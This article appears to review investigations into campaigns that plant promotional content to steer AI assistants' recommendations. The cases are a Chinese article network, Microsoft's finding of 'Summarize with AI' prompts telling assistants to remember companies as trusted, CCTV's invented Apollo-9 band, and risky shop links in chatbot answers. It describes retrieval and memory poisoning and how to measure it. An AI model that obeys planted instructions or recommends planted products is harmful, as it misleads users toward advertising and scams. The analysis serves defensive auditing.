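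In a second test, the researchers asked eight assistants about 14 product categories, each with a client that had run a long campaign. The assistants named the client 52% of the time and the category's leading brand 68% of the time. They named the client at least 79% of the time in five categories, but at most 17% of the time in four others, including cat food and air conditioners.

These figures don't support the abstract's claim that the work demonstrates such articles are effective. A leading brand can't serve as a control arm because its rate doesn't tell us how often the assistants would have named the client without the articles. The body of the paper more carefully describes the results as associations.

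One bicycle brand provides better evidence that an assistant used the network's text. Since June 2024, 188 accounts had published 1,185 promotions for the brand, many of which called it the "king" in a hierarchy of "one king and four queens". Wenxin repeated this hierarchy in two of three answers. The odd phrase helps trace the source of an answer, like the unique details that researchers plant in their own live pages. But a car website had published the same claim, along with a long passage identical to one in a network article, and the researchers couldn't tell which had copied the other. Wenxin might also have recommended the brand even without the slogan. Google's AI Overviews called a rival the "king" and attributed the brand's title to commercial promotion.

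### Prompts that ask to be remembered

Microsoft found a different kind of campaign, aimed at changing an assistant's memory instead of its search results. For a report published in February 2026, its security researchers spent 60 days examining links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found 50 prompts ("over 50" in the summary) from 31 companies with "Summarize with AI" buttons. Each prompt instructed the assistant to remember something favourable about a company, usually that it was a trusted source. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products.

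The explicit instructions are clear evidence of attempts to steer recommendations. But a prompt in an emailed link can affect a recommendation only if someone clicks the link, the assistant saves the instruction and the saved text changes a later answer. Microsoft didn't measure how often any of this happened. It showed an assistant saving a fictional website as a trusted source, but didn't show the assistant recommending it afterwards. It also reported that some earlier attacks no longer worked on Copilot.

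A saved instruction belongs to one account, unlike a live page, so its effect would be fairly easy to measure. An auditor could compare the answers from two accounts, one with the instruction and one without.

### A fitness band with quantum sensors

On 15 March 2026, China Central Television (CCTV) used its annual consumer-rights broadcast to show how GEO vendors work. According to China Media Project's *ai poisoning* (2026), an industry insider, at CCTV's request, invented a fitness band called the Apollo-9 and used GEO software to write and publish articles about it.

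According to CCTV's own account, reprinted in Huanqiu's *3·15晚会曝光!有人向AI“投毒”,你搜索的答案可能是广告*, two articles went online first. Two hours later, the insider asked an assistant what the Apollo-9 was like. The assistant praised the band's "quantum entanglement sensing", using an article from that morning as its source. The insider then published 11 fake reviews and rankings over three days and asked for a good fitness band without naming one. Two assistants recommended the Apollo-9 near the top of their lists.

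Because the product didn't exist, the articles almost certainly caused those two recommendations. But CCTV didn't report how many assistants the insider tried or how often, so we can't calculate a success rate. We also can't infer from the demonstration how well the vendors' real campaigns work. One vendor told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients and could get them into the top three on any platform, but it had a commercial incentive to claim this.

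The blogger aritang reports that a Bilibili user repeated the trick with another fake product the next day. Assistants later called the Apollo-9 a fabrication, but aritang attributes this to news coverage, which had become the main source about the product, rather than to any new ability to detect fakes.

### The official response

At the end of April, China's internet regulator announced a campaign against the misuse of AI. Its notice, translated by GMT8 Press, lists malicious marketing through GEO as a form of "AI data poisoning". By July, the regulator had acted against more than 26,000 accounts and 14,000 AI products, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). These totals also cover other offences, such as unlabelled AI content, so they don't show how many GEO accounts the regulator closed.

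In the network that Tang and colleagues mapped, the number of accounts publishing promotions each month didn't fall after the broadcast. But the broadcast had used ranked lists as its example, and the share of promotions with rankings in their titles on the main Bilibili accounts dropped from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles built around a buyer's question became more common.

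The bicycle campaign kept publishing rankings until September, then switched almost entirely to other formats within days. Tang and colleagues note that the switch coincided with a second official bulletin, which they say named GEO marketing. But the text in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) doesn't mention GEO, so the timing may be a coincidence.

### Risky shops in 9% of answers

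Podqi, a company that sells brands protection against counterfeits, looked for risky websites in chatbot answers instead of starting from a campaign. In September 2026, it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands, including Lululemon and Birkenstock, and whether those brands had regional websites. Across 6,795 answers collected in two rounds, risky websites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, or about 9% overall (Antipov, 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*).

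Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, which draws on The Verge's report, says that 57% of the answers with a risky site recommended it as a place to shop, 34% included it without comment, and 9% warned against it. The answers that recommended a risky site made up about 5% of all answers.

It isn't clear that outsiders steered these answers. Podqi counted abandoned web addresses as risky because a scammer might take them over later. In some cases, the assistants invented regional shops that the brands never had. These answers can endanger shoppers even if nobody planted anything. The same doubt applies to the fake copies of real shops that the scam-checking service Ask Silver found in ChatGPT's answers in June. Shah (2026), in *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites*, reports that an Ask Silver representative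 suggested that someone might have deliberately "poisoned" ChatGPT.

Podqi benefits if brands worry about fake shops, and a broad definition of "risky" produces a higher rate. The rate also depends on the questions. Those about regional sites and international delivery led to risky addresses in 16% of answers. *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, from Netcraft, a security company with a similar interest, found malicious links in only 1.7% of 2,905 responses, but Netcraft had asked for the login pages of large banks and retailers.

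### What each investigation establishes

| | Someone tried | The page reached the assistant | The answer recommended it | The page caused this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Known for two articles, inferred for the rest | Yes, on at least eight assistants | Named the client in 52% of answers | Not tested |
| Microsoft | Yes | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| CCTV | Yes, but staged | Yes | Yes, on two assistants | Almost certainly |
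| Podqi | Not shown | Risky sites appeared in 9% of answers | Yes, in about 5% of answers | Not tested |

CCTV could draw some conclusions about causes because its product was invented. For a real product, the control rate (how often an assistant would recommend it without the campaign) is unknown. Suppose Tessivac, the invented vacuum brand, were real, and investigators found 200 paid articles about it and an assistant that recommended it in 40% of answers. If Tessivac were popular and magazines liked it, the rate without the articles might be 38%. If nobody else had heard of it, the rate might be 2%. Investigators couldn't tell which from the assistant's current answers, because the observed rate would be 40% in both cases.

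In Tang and colleagues' first test, answers named the client 59% of the time when at least one cited page named it, and 15% of the time otherwise. This difference doesn't prove that the cited pages influenced the answers, because a popular brand will appear more often in both even if the pages have no effect.

### Partial comparisons from past records

Investigators can't randomise a campaign that has already happened, but past records can sometimes stand in for a control arm.

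If someone asked an assistant the same questions before the campaign began and saved the answers, the investigator can use them to calculate an earlier rate. As in a live test, the investigator also needs controls, which here are saved answers about similar brands that had no campaign. If the archive includes the pages the assistant read, the investigator can also run a frozen replay without the campaign's pages. Few such archives exist, because someone has to choose the right questions before anyone knows about the campaign.

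Publication dates can rule out some causes, since an article from June can't explain a recommendation from May. They are more useful when many clients start campaigns at different times, because the investigator can then compare each client's recommendations before and after its start, using clients that haven't started yet as controls. But clients choose when to start. If Tessivac launches a better vacuum and buys articles in the same week, its recommendation rate may rise because of the vacuum. Pauses between campaigns are of limited help because the old articles usually stay online.

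The same comparison works in reverse when articles are removed. Suppose a platform deletes the articles of 30 clients, and their average recommendation rate falls from 50% to 41%. The rate for 30 similar clients whose articles stay online falls from 48% to 46%. The estimated effect of the deletion is 9 − 2 = 7 percentage points. This could understate the articles' influence, because copies may remain on other sites. Most of the assistants in Tang and colleagues' test reached the network mainly through such copies. News coverage of the removal could instead make the estimate too high, as it did when assistants retrieved reports that the Apollo-9 was fake.

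Such removals do happen. Gadget Review's *ChatGPT Shopping Results Are Being Hijacked by Scammers* quotes a ChatGPT representative as saying the company had removed fraudulent websites from its search index. To use these removals as a test, outsiders would need to know which pages were removed and when. China's regulator replaces much of each account name with asterisks in its September bulletin, so researchers can't easily match its examples to changes in answers.

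### The campaigns nobody finds

Each investigation found only campaigns its method could detect. Tang and colleagues looked for client names in titles and for accounts that post together. An operator who used a separate account for each client, wrote new titles and spread the articles over several months could avoid all three signs of coordination. Microsoft saw only links people had sent by email. The campaigns investigators find may be the careless ones, and we shouldn't assume that the others look or perform the same.

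A second detection method with a different starting point is a good check on the first. Tang and colleagues followed the assistants' citations to 29 Baijiahao accounts that their search had not found, and 12 of these met the rule for inclusion in the network.

Failed campaigns are easy to overlook for a different reason. An investigator who starts from an assistant's answers sees only the pages it cited, so GEO will look more effective than it is. Tang and colleagues started from the accounts, so they could also see failures. The assistants cited only 17 of the 453 accounts that had promoted the clients in their first test (13 of 62 on Baijiahao and 4 of 391 on Bilibili). The assistants might have cited the others in response to different questions, but most of those accounts probably had little effect on these nine topics.

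Even this approach may miss many failures. The second test covered only clients with long, steady campaigns, and a client whose articles achieve nothing is more likely to stop paying. The 52% rate could therefore be too high for a typical client.

To find out how many campaigns a detector misses, auditors could buy small campaigns for harmless invented products from several vendors, then check how many the detector finds. They could also count how often assistants recommend each product. Because the auditors would know about every campaign they had bought, their results would include the failures, unlike results based on campaigns found in the wild.
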